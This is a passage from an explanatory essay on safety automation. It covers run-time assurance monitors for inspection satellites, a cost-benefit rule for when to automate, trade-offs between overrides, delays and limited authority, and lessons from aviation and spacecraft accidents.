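
Another objection is that drivers will stop paying attention if the car can save them. For this reason, Japanese regulators at first wanted automatic braking to reduce the damage in a crash, not to prevent it. A government task force changed the guidelines in 2011, reasoning that drivers seldom see emergency braking work and gain little by relying on a system that acts for only a few seconds. That argument is much weaker for automation that runs all day, such as an autopilot or an AI agent, because relying on it frees the operator to do something else.

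### Run-time assurance

Nobody can check in advance every command that a large neural network might give. Run-time assurance puts a simpler program, the monitor, between the network and the machine it controls. The monitor passes on safe commands and changes or replaces unsafe ones. Engineers then mainly have to verify the monitor, which is small enough to analyse.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for satellites that inspect other satellites at close range. A neural network proposes how to move, and the monitor enforces 14 limits at once, covering motion, power, temperature and the distance to other objects. The human operator chooses the network, sets the limits and can override both the network and the monitor with scripted commands.

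One such limit might require a satellite always to be able to stop before it reaches the one it is inspecting. If the satellite can slow down by *a* metres per second every second and is *x* metres away, its speed *v* is safe as long as

*v*² ≤ 2*ax*.

If *a* is 0.02, the speed limit is 2 metres per second at 100 metres and 1 metre per second at 25 metres. The monitor allows any movement the network commands below the limit, regardless of the reason for the command.

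Hobbs and colleagues mostly use control barrier functions, which are quantities that stay at or above zero while the machine is safe. Here, 2*ax* − *v*² would be one. The monitor restricts how fast this quantity may fall as it nears zero, so it changes the command slightly at first and more as the danger grows. This is less crude than waiting until the limit and then braking at full power. For limits that do not fit this form, such as total fuel use, the program switches to a backup controller.

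Auto GCAS works in much the same way, with a pilot in place of the neural network, so its rescues are some of the best practical evidence for the idea. The evidence for satellites comes from simulations and laboratory tests, and Hobbs and colleagues left for future work the question of how well operators can supervise the system.

Networks trained with the monitor switched on could come to depend on it to get them out of risky states instead of learning to avoid those states. Penalising a network each time the monitor stepped in could prevent this. Without such a penalty, a network that looks safe in tests may be much less safe if the monitor fails.

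A monitor's main weakness is that it can enforce only the limits people give it, using the measurements it receives. If the distance sensor reads 100 metres when the true distance is 25, the monitor will allow a speed of 2 metres per second. The satellite needs 100 metres to stop from that speed, so it will hit the other satellite even though the monitor is working as designed.

The backup also has to work. Hitomi's backup, a thruster-based safe mode, was fairly simple, but nobody had verified the numbers it used. For an AI agent on the open web, there may be no formula like the one for stopping distance.

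### A rule for when to automate

All these proposals let a machine act in some cases where a person might have acted better. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses expected value to decide whether a person or a machine should do a job. The calculation requires the chance that each will miss a real failure or respond when nothing has failed, how good or bad the outcome of each right or wrong decision would be, and how often failures happen.

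A simpler version works if every loss is equally bad. Over a given number of operating hours, let *H* be the number of hazards that would end in a loss without the automation, and *r* the share of them that it rescues. Let *F* be the number of false activations, and *s* the share of those that end in a loss. The automation prevents *H* × *r* losses and causes *F* × *s*, so it is worth having when

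*H* × *r* > *F* × *s*.

Suppose that 2 hazards occur in 100,000 hours of operation and the automation keeps 90 per cent of them from ending in a loss. It then prevents 1.8 losses. If it also activates falsely 20 times, and 5 per cent of those activations end in a loss, it causes 1 loss. The net benefit is 0.8 losses avoided per 100,000 hours, even though false activations outnumber real hazards ten to one.

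The benefit disappears when the share of false activations that end in a loss reaches 1.8 ÷ 20, or 9 per cent. Designers can stay below that figure without making false activations rarer. They can limit the machine's authority so that a false activation does less harm, or give the operator an override that works in the time available. The first version of MCAS was weak in both respects, and two of the three known flights on which a faulty vane triggered it crashed.

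When the losses are unequal, as they often are, each side of the rule has to be multiplied by the size of its loss. If a loss caused by a false activation were only a tenth as bad as one from a missed hazard, the break-even share in this example would rise to 90 per cent. Hitomi's designers were in roughly that position, since a false alarm would have done far less harm than losing the satellite.

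The numbers are hard to obtain, especially *s*. Suppose the engineers in the example have recorded 20 false activations and one loss, giving an estimate of 5 per cent. If the true share were 9 per cent, there would be a 45 per cent chance of seeing no more than one loss. They could therefore run the system for 100,000 hours and still not know whether it was saving anyone.

The rule also assumes that a hazard would have ended in a loss without the automation. Counting hazards that the operator would have dealt with anyway makes the automation look better than it is. In a related analysis, Inagaki concluded that the machine should have control when a person cannot respond effectively in the time available, and that the person should have it otherwise.

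### When one remedy undoes another

As with Auto GCAS, an override that stops false activations can also cancel real rescues. In the example above, suppose the operator stops a share *c* of the false activations that would have ended in a loss, and cancels a share *k* of the rescues. The override prevents 1.0 × *c* losses and causes 1.8 × *k*, so it helps only if *c* is more than 1.8 times *k*.

An operator could easily fail that test. With ten false activations for every real hazard, an operator who went by the odds alone would cancel every activation. That would make *c* and *k* both equal to 1 and remove all the benefit of the automation. To do better, the operator needs information that distinguishes true activations from false ones. Challenger's controllers had such information when they asked the crew to move the inhibit switch.

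The other remedies involve similar trade-offs. These invented variations on the example show how each might turn out per 100,000 hours:

| Design | Losses prevented | Losses caused | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Override that stops 60% of harmful false activations and cancels 10% of rescues | 1.62 | 0.40 | 1.22 |
| Less authority: 70% of hazards rescued, 2% of false activations end in a loss | 1.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
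| Delay to confirm the danger: 60% of hazards rescued, 8 false activations | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

In this example, the delay prevents 12 of the 20 false activations but has no net benefit, because it also uses up time needed for the rescues. With a slower hazard, almost all the rescues might still succeed despite the same delay.

Delay affects warnings and automatic actions differently. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a computer judges danger more accurately if it waits until the last moment, because it has more information by then. But a last-moment warning leaves the driver no time to act on it. Auto GCAS avoids this conflict because it acts without waiting for a response. The early warning that SOLAS requires before an engine shutdown gives people time to respond, but it will be unnecessary more often than a later warning would.

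Stricter checking can also remove protection when it is needed. The redesigned MCAS switches itself off when the two vanes disagree, even if the higher reading is correct. If a hazard is common and people cannot handle it, engineers may need a third sensor to keep the protection working.

Designers also have to decide how much to tell the operator. Inagaki and Sheridan note that if soft or hard protection comes on needlessly but silently, a driver who isn't turning the wheel won't notice it or be annoyed. But silent automation leaves people with a wrong idea of what the machine is doing, which has caused many accidents.

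### A check against other accidents

The cases compared here are mostly well-documented, dramatic events in which a machine did too much. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) covers a wider range, with 37 accidents and other failures involving aircraft, ships, spacecraft, industrial plants, hospitals and other systems, and gives a short judgement of the cause of each.

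They concluded in their review that most of the failures came from fairly simple things that people had overlooked in the hardware, software, procedures or training. The wire label on Dali, the low oil level on Viking Sky and the six minus signs on Hitomi would fit that description well.

The paper attributes at least eight of the failures mainly to people relying too much on the automation, misunderstanding it or not knowing what state it was in. It attributes only three of the aircraft cases directly to software faults. One of these, a Boeing 777's "roller coaster ride", is probably the most similar to Qantas 72.

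Several aircraft got into trouble because part of their automation had switched off. In 1972 the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 over Florida were busy with a landing gear light when someone accidentally switched off the autopilot's altitude hold. The aircraft slowly descended into the Everglades. About 25 years later, an Airbus A300 off the Florida coast levelled out with its automatic throttle disengaged. The crew apparently thought the throttle was still controlling their speed, and the aircraft slowed to almost 40 knots below the set speed and stalled. One button press could disengage the throttle, and the only signs were a colour change on a display and a light going out.

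Limiting the automation's authority would not have helped either crew. Both had plenty of time to correct the problem but did not know about it. These accidents also show a danger of easy overrides, since a pilot who can switch automation off instantly can also do so by accident. Sheridan and Nadler report that most autopilots now give an alert when they disconnect, and some continue the alert until the pilot presses the disconnect button again.

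Limited authority can itself cause trouble when the automation reaches its limit. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine, and the autopilot countered the resulting roll until it could correct no further. The pilot was trying to diagnose the engine and did not notice how much the autopilot was correcting. The aircraft dived, and he regained control only at 9,500 feet. In 1994 ice on the wings of an ATR 72 near Chicago also caused a roll, which the autopilot countered until it reached its limit and disengaged, as designed. The aircraft rolled sharply to the right and crashed.

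Both autopilots hid a growing problem by correcting for it, as Bainbridge had warned automation could. If designers limit a machine's authority, they also need to show the operator how close the machine is to that limit while there is still time to take over gently.

Sheridan and Nadler chose the 37 failures for their lessons rather than at random, and included a confusing ballot paper in Florida and a video recorder's remote control. Like almost any collection of accidents, theirs leaves out the times when the automation worked, so it cannot supply the numbers for the cost-benefit rule. Those numbers must come from records of ordinary operation, such as the flight recordings on which researchers ran NASA's ground collision software.
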